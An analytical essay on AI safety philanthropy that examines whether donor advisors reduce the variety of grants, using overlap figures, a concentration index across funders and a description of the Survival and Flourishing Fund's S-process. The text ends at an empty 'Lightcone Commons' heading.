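Longview's post describes the fund's six 2025 grants by type, without naming the recipients. The policy grants supported training routes into government, discussions between the US and China on AI and arms control, and other work on rules for advanced AI in the US and Europe. The research grants went to groups that study what AI systems can do, whether they could help someone misuse biology, and how rapid progress might affect society. The post refers readers to the fund's annual report for more detail. These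 descriptions are enough to compare the subjects the fund and incumbents support, but not to calculate how many recipients they share.

The 2024 grants are easier to check, because a summary of the fund's report for that year gives the amounts and names four of the ten recipients:

- $733,000 for six European civil society organizations
- $210,000 for the Council on Strategic Risks
- $150,000 for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government
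- $150,000 for CLTR
- $50,000 for Pacific Forum, which convenes unofficial talks between the US and China

Open Philanthropy has also funded the Council on Strategic Risks, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has funded CLTR. So at least two of the ten recipients, which received 28% of the $1,293,000, have also had money from incumbent funders. A full check of the other eight would probably raise both figures. The Council on Strategic Risks is another case of funders supporting different work at the same organization, since Longview paid for research on non-nuclear deterrence and Open Philanthropy paid for biosecurity fellowships.

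Longview's best public example of filling a gap left by large donors is its funding of the six European organizations, which received more than half of the 2024 money. They had been invited to help draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, and Longview argued that they needed money quickly, from varied donors, to remain credibly independent. Good Ventures was poorly placed to provide it because its founders still held a stake in Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates. The two thousand small donors had no such conflict, but the same few grantmakers chose for all of them, and Giving What We Can reports that some of the fund's grants are based on Longview's own reading of other funders' evaluations.

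Before the fund closed, its web page also featured three older grants as examples. Granted AI, a directory that copied the page, lists grants to a Harvard laboratory that studies the inner workings of AI models, the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity for research on germ-killing ultraviolet light, and the Carnegie Endowment for work on how a nuclear war might start. Open Philanthropy has also funded Blueprint Biosecurity. Only the Harvard grant concerns AI, and a charity has reasons to pick well-known grantees as examples for a donation page.

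This small public record will soon stop growing. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview is closing the fund, which has granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022. Longview explains that running the fund takes sustained attention and that its own comparative advantage is in advising major donors. It has promised a final grant report in 2026.

The larger Frontier AI Fund has never published a list of its grants. Longview Philanthropy reported that in its first nine months, to September 2025, the fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations, an average of about $617,000 each. These organizations work on research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy, which together cover nearly all the work an AI safety charity could do. By August 2026, Longview had removed both dollar totals from the fund's page, leaving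 only the number of grantees.

### Kinds of work

The overlap is much higher by subject than by recipient. In its request for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving asks for detailed policy proposals, legal frameworks, ways for major states to cooperate, and practices that AI companies could adopt, such as model evaluations and outside audits. All three of Founders Pledge's testing grants would fit this list, as would most of what the Emerging Challenges Fund supported in 2024 and 2025. CLTR's polling and press work fits less well.

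But the categories are so broad that almost any AI safety donor would overlap with them. A donor who funded tests of dangerous capabilities without ever speaking to an advisor would score 100%. It would be more useful to look at work that other funders support but that does not appear in the advisors' published grants.

On Tallinn's 2025 list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field. It also recommended $244,000 for a network of agent foundations researchers and, in a part of the round devoted to fairness, $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University. None of the Founders Pledge or Longview grants named above is for agent foundations or for the fairness of today's AI systems. The advisors' public grants therefore look more conventional than those of a funder who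 has backed the field for many years.

Some of this is because Tallinn's list has dozens of entries and Founders Pledge made five grants. The Emerging Challenges Fund also requires projects to have broad public appeal, which rules out most mathematical theory. Longview says it uses its private funds for riskier projects, and it has backed work on digital sentience, a subject Good Ventures has dropped. Its unpublished grants could be much more varied than its published ones.

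### What five grants can show

An overlap figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many fundable organizations the incumbent already supports. Suppose an advisor funds 20 of 100 applicants, and 12 of those 20 are also the incumbent's grantees, an overlap of 60%. If the incumbent funds 60 of the 100 applicants, an advisor whose choices were unrelated to the incumbent's would have the same overlap on average. If the incumbent funds only 20, such an advisor would share four grantees with it on average, and 12 would suggest that the two share information, criteria or mistakes.

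Nobody has counted the fundable organizations in AI safety, but Good Ventures probably supports a large share of them, since it has supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic money. Advisors' recommendations are therefore likely to overlap heavily with its grantees even if the advisors choose independently.

The samples are also tiny. If the five Founders Pledge grants were a random sample of the choices it would make, three shared grantees out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. As an illustration, if an independent advisor picked a shared grantee 60% of the time and one that mostly copies incumbents did so 90% of the time, the chance of exactly three out of five would be about 35% for the independent advisor and 7% for the copier. That result would favour independence by nearly five to one. Four out of five would slightly favour copying,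 with chances of 26% for the independent advisor and 33% for the copier. Under the broadest rule in the table, the count is three or four depending on whether Coefficient Giving has ever funded the EvalEval Coalition, which received the smallest of the five grants.

Even a large and complete sample would leave the main question open, because overlap shows that two funders chose the same organization but not why. In a small field, funders can easily make the same choice independently. Sammy Martin, who wrote Founders Pledge's account of its grants, did research at the Center on Long-Term Risk and held a fellowship from PIBBSS. Both organizations are on Tallinn's 2025 list. Someone with that background would know many of the incumbents' grantees and have his own opinions about them.

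### Why advised gifts are hard to trace

Open Philanthropy kept a public database that gave the recipient, subject, amount and date of each listed grant, which makes the comparisons above possible. Advised gifts are much harder to trace. After a donor approves a recommendation, Longview Philanthropy either pays the grantee from one of its own funds or helps the donor pay from a private foundation or donor-advised fund. An American private foundation must list its grants in its tax return but does not have to disclose who recommended them. The sponsor of a donor-advised fund lists grants without naming the donors behind them. An outsider could not connect a gift with Longview from either record.

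Founders Pledge's searchable list, *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, gives the date when it first funded each organization, but Founders Pledge describes the list as incomplete and subject to confidentiality. The dates also don't show whether another institution had funded an organization earlier.

Donors and grantees can have good reasons for this secrecy. Some donors want to avoid the fundraisers a public gift attracts, and a policy group may not want opponents to know who funds it. But secrecy makes it hard to tell which way the public evidence is biased. Advisors may publish their safest grants, which would exaggerate the overlap with incumbents, or the grants that make them look most original, which would understate it.

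Coefficient Giving's records have also become harder to use since it gave up its single database. Anyone repeating these comparisons will depend partly on third-party copies, which can contain errors and will go out of date.

### What disclosure would settle

A list of grantees, amounts, dates and purposes, without donors' names, would be enough to calculate all three measures. The nuclear consortium that includes Longview and Founders Pledge already publishes something close to this. Carnegie Corporation of New York gives each award's total and names the members that supported it, but it doesn't divide the dollars among them and sometimes lists only "Other Funder(s)". If the true overlap rate is near 60%, naming the Frontier AI Fund's 18 grantees would allow an estimate with a margin of roughly 23 percentage points either way. Naming all of the 50 or more projects Longview supported in 2025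 would cut the margin to about 14 points.

To tell inherited choices from independent agreement, outsiders would need to know which applicants an advisor rejected and what Coefficient Giving decided about the same ones. They could then see whether the two agreed more often than the pool of applicants would lead them to expect. They would also need to know who suggested each grant and whether the advisor formed its opinion before hearing the incumbent's. Advisors could record that with little effort by having staff write down a score before they call another funder.

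The overlap could be measured without publishing confidential names. Longview gave Townsend private material on a selection of its grants for his 2023 review, and a reviewer with similar access could publish only the percentages. Prospective donors could do the simplest part themselves, since Longview already shows the Frontier AI Fund's report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. They could check the 18 names against the old Open Philanthropy database and ask Longview whether they may publish the count.

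## What new donors fund when they choose for themselves

Even a complete list of an advisor's grants would not show what the clients would have done without advice. Advisors make AI safety funding less varied only if their clients would have given to the field anyway, and to different organizations. Coefficient Giving argues that many rich people would give little without advice. Its critics assume that donors choosing for themselves would fund work that advisors overlook.

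### How much the rich give away

Coefficient Giving claimed in its relaunch essay that three in four of the richest US billionaires have given away less than 5% of their fortunes. It cited no source, but the figure matches Forbes's 2025 analysis of the 400 richest Americans, which also found that 40% of them had given away less than 1%. Forbes divides each person's estimated lifetime donations by the sum of those donations and the person's current net worth.

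The share has since grown to two-thirds in 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor (2023), and to nearly 80% by September 2026, the highest since Forbes began scoring in 2020, according to *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* in Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition. Yet the lifetime donations of the 400 rose by $47 billion in a year, to at least $366 billion, an increase of about 15%. Their wealth rose by 21%, so the percentage they had given away fell. For example, a founder with $10 billion who has given $600 million scores 5.7%. If his shares then double in price, his score drops to 2.9%, even though his donations are unchanged. *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning* (Randall, 2026) reports an estimate by the wealth-data firm Altrata that donations by the US ultra-wealthy also grew, by 43% between 2022 and 2025.

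Forbes also doesn't count pledges or money still in foundations or donor-advised funds, because charities haven't received it yet. Six Anthropic co-founders joined the Forbes 400 in 2026, according to Charter 97's *Состояние 400 богатейших американцев достигло рекордных $8 трлн* (2026). Their promise to give away 80% of their wealth will not raise their scores until the money reaches charities. A low score for donors like them may reflect how recently they became rich.

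The record of earlier pledges is a better guide to what they will do, and it isn't encouraging. In August, Fortune (2025) reported calculations by the Institute for Policy Studies on the Giving Pledge, which asks signers to give away half their wealth. Of the living couples who signed in 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had done so. Of 22 American signers who have died, eight had kept the pledge by then. In September, Fortune (2025) added that about a quarter of all signers had known donations of less than $1 million over the previous ten years, though many rich people give through their own foundations in ways that are hard to trace.

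None of these figures compares donors who have advisors with donors who don't. Many billionaires already employ plenty of advisors. P150, a network of advisors to the ultra-wealthy whose early running costs Open Philanthropy helped pay, polled its 423 members about their clients' giving in 2024. They reported $60 billion, about 9% of all philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy Advising Is a ‘Wild West’* (2025). These are the advisors' own estimates, but they make it hard to attribute low giving to a shortage of advice.

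Coefficient Giving makes the more specific claim that donors hold back because they aren't confident about what to fund. This claim is based on people who were talking to an advisor, and people who lack that confidence are the most likely to seek one out. A donor may also find it easier to say she lacks good options than to admit she isn't ready to give the money away. The claim is still plausible for AI safety, where an outsider can hardly tell a good research group from a bad one.

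Others think the money will come eventually. David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy told Transformer that he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through on their pledges, asking what else they would do with the money: "Leave your kid $14b?" In the past, most technology billionaires turned to charity long after their companies went public, often in retirement. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg started earlier, around the time Facebook went public, and Callahan thinks this changed what people expect of those who get rich in technology. If he is right, advisors mostly cause donors to give some years earlier than they otherwise would. That could still matter a lot to people who think the dangerous period in AI is close.

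If advice leads donors to give more, it could increase funding for groups the incumbent doesn't support, even while it raises overlap with the incumbent's grantees. Suppose a donor acting alone would give $2 million to AI safety, with 20% going to the incumbent's grantees and $1.6 million to other groups. An advisor raises her overlap to 60%. If she still gives $2 million, the other groups get only $800,000. If she gives $5 million, they get $2 million. In this example, the other groups gain only if advice more than doubles her giving, to above $4 million.

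### Four funders with their own staff

Organizations that already choose their own grants make it easier to study what donors would fund without an advisor. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, concentrates on academic research. It gave about $10 million to AI safety through 27 grants in 2025 and may give twice that in 2026. It also helps fund the Alignment Project, a £27 million programme run by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

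Incumbents have funded alignment research for a decade, but the Alignment Project found many of its researchers elsewhere. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, outside experts and a moderation board reviewed them, and the institute chose 60. One grant went to economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Another went to Stanford researchers who want to make the results of training more predictable. The list of partners doesn't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but it does include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, which put in £5.6 million. Schmidt Sciences' own choices may be less independent of the field's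 existing network than they look, since its listed staff include JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, has spent its most visible money on quite different causes. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the first wave of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million in unrestricted funding to 208 community organizations across the United States, or about $195,000 each, from nearly 3,000 applicants. A second wave of $9.5 million went mostly to health groups, including one that helps poor patients get hospital bills forgiven and one that looks for new uses for existing drugs. It also paid to train local journalists to use AI. None of the second-wave recipients is an AI safety organization.

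The foundation has promised the fund another $50 million for 2026, a small part of the $1 billion or more that it plans to invest within a year. One of its priorities is "AI resilience", a programme led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. Outside estimates put the foundation's AI safety spending in 2026 at around $250 million. Coefficient Giving also funds biosecurity and model safety, so the foundation's overlap with incumbents could be much higher there than in the community fund. Berger takes for granted that the foundation won't defer to Coefficient Giving, but its staff may still reach the same conclusions.

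Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also makes for-profit investments. It gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans about $100 million for 2026. It works on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and how advanced AI systems might cooperate. It joined Longview in setting up the Digital Sentience Consortium, so both chose the same neglected subject, although Macroscopic has its own staff and Longview is an advisor partly funded by Good Ventures. Macroscopic's independence from Coefficient Giving made a clear difference here, but Longview's clients could have funded the same research by following its advice.

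The fourth funder, Humanity AI, is a $500 million, five-year initiative of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard and Omidyar Network. The list of its first grants, in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, confirms that none of the 12 grantees is an alignment research centre. Ten organizations got $500,000 each, among them:

- the AI Now Institute, for policy research on AI's effects on labour, the climate and government
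- the Distributed AI Research Institute, for research that starts from communities
- the Pulitzer Center, to help journalists report on AI
- Partnership on AI, which brings companies, academics and civil society together
- the Council on Foreign Relations, for policy analysis

The remaining $3 million went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society, with the Digital Public Library of America, that will hold discussions in libraries about how communities want AI to be used. Humanity AI (2026) announced an open call in September for another $10 million. The call invites applicants who haven't usually seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI, and covers education, work, and the arts and humanities. The initiative's other two areas are democracy and security. Security is the closest to AI safety, since the MacArthur Foundation describes it as holding the people who build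 AI to the highest standards of safety.

| Funder | Money | Main kinds of work | Connection with incumbents or advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million for AI safety in 2025 | Academic safety research | Funds the Alignment Project alongside the Tactical Opportunities Fund |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million in community grants; $1 billion or more planned in all areas | Community groups, health, local news, AI resilience | Likely to share subjects with Coefficient Giving in AI resilience |
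| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million in 2025; $100 million planned for 2026 | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | Founded the Digital Sentience Consortium with Longview and The Navigation Fund |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years; $8 million in first grants | Rights, work, education, journalism, public participation | No alignment research centre among the first 12 grantees |

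Humanity AI differs most from the incumbents, yet it is also a pooled fund and a sponsored project of Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. This sponsorship can be purely administrative, and there is no sign that the advisor picks the grants. Still, donors can pool their money and work with an advisor without ending up with Coefficient Giving's list. Its founding foundations were already more concerned with AI's current harms to workers, schools and communities than with systems that escape human control.

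These foundations also repeat one another's choices. AI Now received $500,000 from the pooled fund and $2 million from the MacArthur Foundation for work on national security. A new independent donor who asked Ford or MacArthur where to give would probably also inherit an established funder's priorities, though from a different funder.

A donor who joined Humanity AI would make AI safety funding more diverse if the field is defined broadly enough to include civil rights and working conditions, a large area that Coefficient Giving's AI programme mostly doesn't fund. Under the narrower definition that most AI safety funders use, the field would lose her money. Many critics of the advisors want something in between, such as new bets on alignment or more support for campaigners who want to stop AI development, but Humanity AI's first grants include little of either.

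### Gifts by Anthropic's staff

All four of these funders have professional staff, and some of the foundations behind Humanity AI have made grants for generations. A 30-year-old engineer who has just sold her first shares has no staff or history of grantmaking, and she is less likely to have a mission that predates the money. The four funders' choices show that funders who don't defer to Coefficient Giving can spend very differently from it, but they don't show that a novice would.

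The political gifts of Anthropic employees are closer to her situation. In March 2026, Transformer tallied federal campaign records and found that they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four Democrats: Alex Bores, Valerie Foushee, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Such gifts can't go through an advisor's charitable fund, because US law bars charities from supporting candidates. The law also limits a person's gifts to a federal candidate to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together. Even if each donor gave the maximum to all four candidates, there were at least 15 donors, and probably many more.

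These donors chose without an advisor's portfolio and backed politicians such as Bores and Wiener, whom people in AI safety had been promoting as champions. One AI safety researcher said on the EA Forum that they had given $129,000 to Bores, Wiener and similar causes in 2025, more than their income that year. The donors seem to have been willing to take risks and move quickly, but they mostly chose candidates their friends were already discussing. The sums are tiny compared with the shares that Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity, and political giving may not predict charitable giving. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation, including Bores and Foushee, so an employee could back the same people without departing from the company's position.

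Founders Pledge has better evidence on new donors who choose for themselves, since its members gave only a fifth of their first decade's donations to charities it had recommended. But a member who chose AI safety without advice would be unusual, and would most likely have learned about it from people already in the field.

### Following a famous donor

Donors can also follow an incumbent funder without an advisor, by looking at what it funds. The economists Karlan and List tested a version of this with TechnoServe, a US anti-poverty charity that had a matching grant from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. Some appeals named the foundation as the source of the match, some mentioned an anonymous matching donor, and others mentioned no matching donor.

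More people gave when the appeal named the Gates Foundation as the matching donor than in either of the other groups, one of which was offered an anonymous match, but the average gift was the same size, according to J-PAL's *How can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People’s Donations?*, a summary by a research network that runs and collects such experiments. Since both matches promised extra money, comparing them isolates the effect of the name. The name had the strongest effect on people who had given to other poverty charities the foundation supported. Karlan and List think that donors treated the foundation's support as a sign of quality. Two other fundraising experiments and a survey experiment fit that explanation, though they don't rule out others.

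The result supports Coefficient Giving's claim that doubts about quality keep people from giving, since some people who would otherwise have given nothing gave once a trusted funder had vouched for the charity. It also suggests that the donors most open to an established funder's endorsement are those who already have ties to it. Anthropic employees who attend effective altruism conferences may have such ties to Good Ventures, and could copy its published grants.

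However, the experiment measured gifts to only one charity, so it could not show whether the extra donors took money away from other charities, which is what matters for variety. The appeals also went to ordinary donors, whose gifts are too small to justify the effort of checking a charity. Someone with $5 million to give has much more reason to check and more people willing to help. Good Ventures is also far less famous than the Gates Foundation, so its name might carry a lot of weight within AI safety but mean nothing to a new donor from outside.

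### What researchers know about advisors

No peer-reviewed study appears to have measured how an advisor changes what a wealthy donor funds. Most of the research relies on advisors' accounts of their own work. For *Donor Advisors and Philanthropic Strategy* (2008), Backer and Friedland interviewed 75 accountants, lawyers, private bankers, philanthropic advisors and others about whether and how they shape their clients' strategies. Such interviews can describe how advisors try to influence donors, but advisors can't know what their clients would have done without them. *Lifting the Curtain on Philanthropy Advising* describes advisors as "active agents" rather than passive helpers, and reports that they disagree about how to choose causes and judge results. If so, a donor's choice of advisor could matter as much as her decision to use one.

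Advisors don't always move donors toward the advisors' own preferences. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Advising Philanthropists* describes how the firm Phīla Engaged Giving advised on the creation of The Share Fund, whose donors handed all grant decisions to a committee of people of colour. An AI safety advisor could suggest a similar arrangement, such as a panel of researchers who disagree with Coefficient Giving.

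Advisors can also misunderstand their clients. The Philanthropic Initiative, a consultancy, surveyed 300 professional advisors and 103 wealthy clients for a 2026 study. The advisors were often wrong about what motivated their clients to give, according to InvestmentNews' *Philanthropy talk is now standard in wealth advising* (2026). These were general advisors, who have less interest than Coefficient Giving or Longview in where the money goes. A specialist who makes the same mistake is likely to substitute their own priorities for the client's, particularly if the client hasn't yet formed any.

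Donors who don't use professional advisors often ask their peers instead. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Client Survey on Philanthropic Advice* (2015) found that, of 167 wealthy donors with private foundations, 35% preferred to ask another philanthropist for guidance, 28% would ask nobody and 16% would ask a professional adviser. The survey is old, and The Philanthropic Initiative (2026) reports that wealthy people increasingly rely on advisors. But if new AI donors behave like those in the survey, without advisors they would most often turn to their peers. For an Anthropic employee, many of those peers are colleagues who read the same forums and know the same charities.

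## Whether more donors means more independent judgement

If hundreds of Anthropic's employees became AI safety donors, the field would have more sources of funding but might gain few independent opinions about what to fund.

The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. No donor dominates, and the foundation takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. But a single team of 12 runs it, so it adds the independent judgement of only one new funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, has one main donor, Jaan Tallinn, but uses a panel of evaluators who can each back projects the others dislike.

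### How much each funder controls

The best public estimates are in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, updated on 1 November 2026. The shares in the table are calculated from its figures.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 54.0% | Staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 13.5% | Staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 10.8% | Staff, and donors who use portfolios |
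| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 5.4% | Staff |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | 5.4% | Staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 3.5% | 12 part-time evaluators and the funders |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2.4% | 15 part-time evaluators and the funders |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 2.2% | JueYan Zhang |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 1.1% | Staff |
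| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 0.6% | Staff |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | 0.5% | A team of four |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 0.4% | Individual regrantors and donors |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1M | $4M | 0.2% | One fund manager |

These numbers are rough, and some money may appear twice. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants of its own. The biggest number is also one of the least precise. The $409 million for 2025 is the total of the grants published by two of Coefficient Giving's funds, while the $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. By 1 November those two funds had published about $287 million of 2026 grants, though their lists omit some large ones, including $160 million to an organization called Resolution.

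An earlier edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* put Longview's 2026 figure at $350 million. The running total on Longview's website had risen by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the compiler doubled that increase to cover a full year. The November edition instead uses a $200 million target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. If the website total was right, Longview had nearly reached that target by June, so $200 million may be too low. But doubling half a year's increase can just as easily give too high a figure, because it would count any large spring gifts twice.

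Most of the growth between the two years came from organizations already in the field, with Coefficient Giving alone accounting for nearly half of the increase. The earlier edition remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time and little money had yet come from newly converted donors. One exception since then is Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who in September 2026 committed €50 million over three to seven years and has his own team to spend it. Longview may have other new donors among its clients, but it doesn't name them.

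### A concentration index

Economists measure concentration in a market by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. For grantmaking, if s₁ to sₙ are the shares of the year's money that each of n funders controls, the index is:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the chance that two dollars picked at random were allocated by the same funder. If one funder controls everything, H is 1, and if ten funders control equal amounts, it is 0.1. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

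Coefficient Giving's squared share for 2026 is 0.54², or about 0.292. The OpenAI Foundation adds 0.018, Longview 0.012 and the other ten funders together 0.008, for a total of 0.33. Counting Coefficient Giving and Longview as one bloc, with their shares added before squaring, raises the total to 0.45.

| Assumption | 2025 | 2026, Longview at $200M | 2026, Longview at $350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every funder judges separately | 0.54 (1.8 equal funders) | 0.33 (3.0) | 0.30 (3.3) |
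| Coefficient Giving and Longview are one bloc | 0.69 (1.4) | 0.45 (2.2) | 0.48 (2.1) |

The first row assumes that Longview's staff judge independently, although Good Ventures has probably paid for around half of Longview's running costs. The second assumes that Longview always spends money as Coefficient Giving would, which its support for digital sentience contradicts. The true index is between the two. If Longview copied Coefficient Giving half the time and judged independently otherwise, the 2026 index would be about 0.39.

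Longview's independence matters more as it grows, as the last two columns show. An extra $150 million makes the field less concentrated if Longview judges separately from Coefficient Giving, but more concentrated if it follows Coefficient Giving. A donor choosing between the two advisors to add variety is assuming that Longview judges separately, as in the first row.

Judgement became less concentrated between 2025 and 2026 on either assumption. Some of the fall is due to missing data, because Astralis was already making grants in 2025 but has no figure for that year. If only $700 million of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for AI, the 2026 index is lower still, at 0.26 with separate judges or 0.37 with the bloc.

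The OpenAI Foundation explains a large part of the change, since the 2026 index would be 0.42 without it. Its $250 million is an estimate based on more than $130 million of grants that it was finalizing in June and still hadn't listed by November. It also has ties to the older funders. It hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease, and Michael Belinsky, who had run the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving and the foundation chose many of the same issues and that his staff tried to "share notes". This can prevent duplicate grants, but it can also make the two funders' mistakes more alike.

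### Outside money in Coefficient Giving's AI fund

In October 2025, when Open Philanthropy argued that AI donors should mostly give independently, its partnerships team was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving. The team invites inquiries from donors who give at least $250,000 a year. If each donor gave only that much, together they gave about $5 million a year, though some may have given far more. These donors made the final decisions themselves, so a few may have become new judges of what to fund. Contributors to the pooled fund that opened in November 2025 do not make the final decisions.

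Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published how much outside money the AI fund has taken, only totals across all its causes. Outside donors gave over $100 million in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025, mostly to global health, which leaves at most about $150 million for everything else. Over the same two years, Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Even if all of that $150 million had gone to AI safety, Good Ventures would still have supplied roughly 70% of the money. Its share was probably higher, since outside donors also supported other causes.

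So by the end of 2025 the relaunch had probably changed little about who paid for AI safety grants, and nothing about who chose them. That could change once Anthropic's lock-ups end in 2027. Coefficient Giving also seems to expect demand for individual advice. In October 2026 it announced that Joe Huston would lead the partnerships team and oversee the expansion of its "bespoke advisory practice for major philanthropists".

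Berger has played down how dominant his organization will become. In July he spoke about leaving room for others, and in September he told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In 2025 it was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation. By late August 2026 it had spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025, but he said it wouldn't reach half of Gates's size this year. He said nobody there has much idea what will happen after that, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make up their own minds.

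These comparisons are with philanthropy as a whole. If AI fortunes produce the $40 billion a year that Berger and Smith discussed, Coefficient Giving's expected $2 billion for 2026 would be 5% of that. But it controls more than half of the AI safety money in the table. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that roughly half of the $2 billion is a one-off allocation to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, so AI safety is a larger part of Coefficient Giving's ordinary work than the $2 billion total suggests. Berger could therefore be right about philanthropy as a whole while his staff remain dominant in AI safety.

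TNW also points out that the next wave of money comes from shares in the companies whose systems the grantees examine. A thousand Anthropic employees would count as a thousand sources, but the value of their gifts would depend on one share price. If AI shares crashed, they might all cut their giving in the same year, even if they had chosen their grantees independently. Astralis's grantees have some protection because it refuses money from AI companies' staff, and Good Ventures' grantees have some because its older fortune came from Facebook.

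### The S-process

Some funders have tried to add judges directly. The oldest of these designs is the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to distribute Tallinn's money. The fund calls its evaluators Recommenders. A round works as follows:

1. An applicant asks for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that any one of about 40 people can approve from a personal budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. An approval guarantees the application a place in the round, and Recommenders can add applications that didn't get one.
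2. Each Recommender draws a curve for each project they evaluate, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The first $100,000 might be worth a lot and the fifth much less.
3. Software simulates the spending. The Recommenders take turns, and at each turn the software gives a slice of that person's budget to whichever project they value most at that point.
4. The Recommenders discuss the results, using votes to decide which projects to talk about, and revise their curves.
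5. The funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, which determine how much money each of them controls.
6. The funder makes final adjustments, and remains free to support projects that the process rejected.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that the design favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Suppose three Recommenders have $100,000 each. One rates a dollar for an obscure theory group at 9, and the other two rate it at 0. All three rate a dollar for a well-known laboratory at 6. A committee that averaged the scores would rate the theory group at 3 and give the laboratory all $300,000. Under the S-process, the theory group gets $100,000.

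In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a simulated Recommender that spent money according to the average of everyone's curves, which allows a rough check on real grants. FAR.AI, a research group that Coefficient Giving and Founders Pledge have both funded, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from this simulated average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nothing from it, and nearly all of its $1.6 million came from the three Recommenders on the Freedom Track, one of the round's two specialized panels. The average therefore favoured a group that incumbents already support heavily, while a group missing from the advisors' public grants got its money from a few individuals. The comparison isn't clean, since the simulated Recommender may have skipped projects that others had already funded.

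The panel also changes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six Recommenders, three of whom were among the nine named in 2025, though there may be more repeats among anonymous members. Other donors can use the panel's judgement too, because the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the Recommenders' choices beyond what Tallinn could pay for.

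Tallinn's own contribution hardly changed, from $34.3 million in 2025 to $34.1 million in 2026. The growth came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder and gave $29 million, or 46% of the total. His money made judgement more diverse, because 12 part-time evaluators who don't answer to Coefficient Giving advised on where it went, but he was already a donor in the field and so not a new source of funds. If the table grouped money by who owned it instead of who judged the grants, his contributions here and to Lightcone Commons would move to Coefficient Giving's row, and the 2026 index would rise from 0.33 to about 0.35.

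But the judges don't have complete freedom. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that operates the process, acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not processed some applications the evaluators wanted to fund. The organizers had also asked a panel of nine outside organizations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Three of the four organizations the fund has named (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received Tallinn's money in 2025, so established grantees were commenting on newer applicants. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process and now runs a competing platform, called the fund "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows.

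The evaluators are also short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications and that the organizers expected each Recommender to spend 30 hours. Split equally, that is less than nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz usually spends more than 30 hours and still feels rushed. Judges with so little time are likely to rely on reputation, which helps groups that others have already funded.

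### Lightcone Commons

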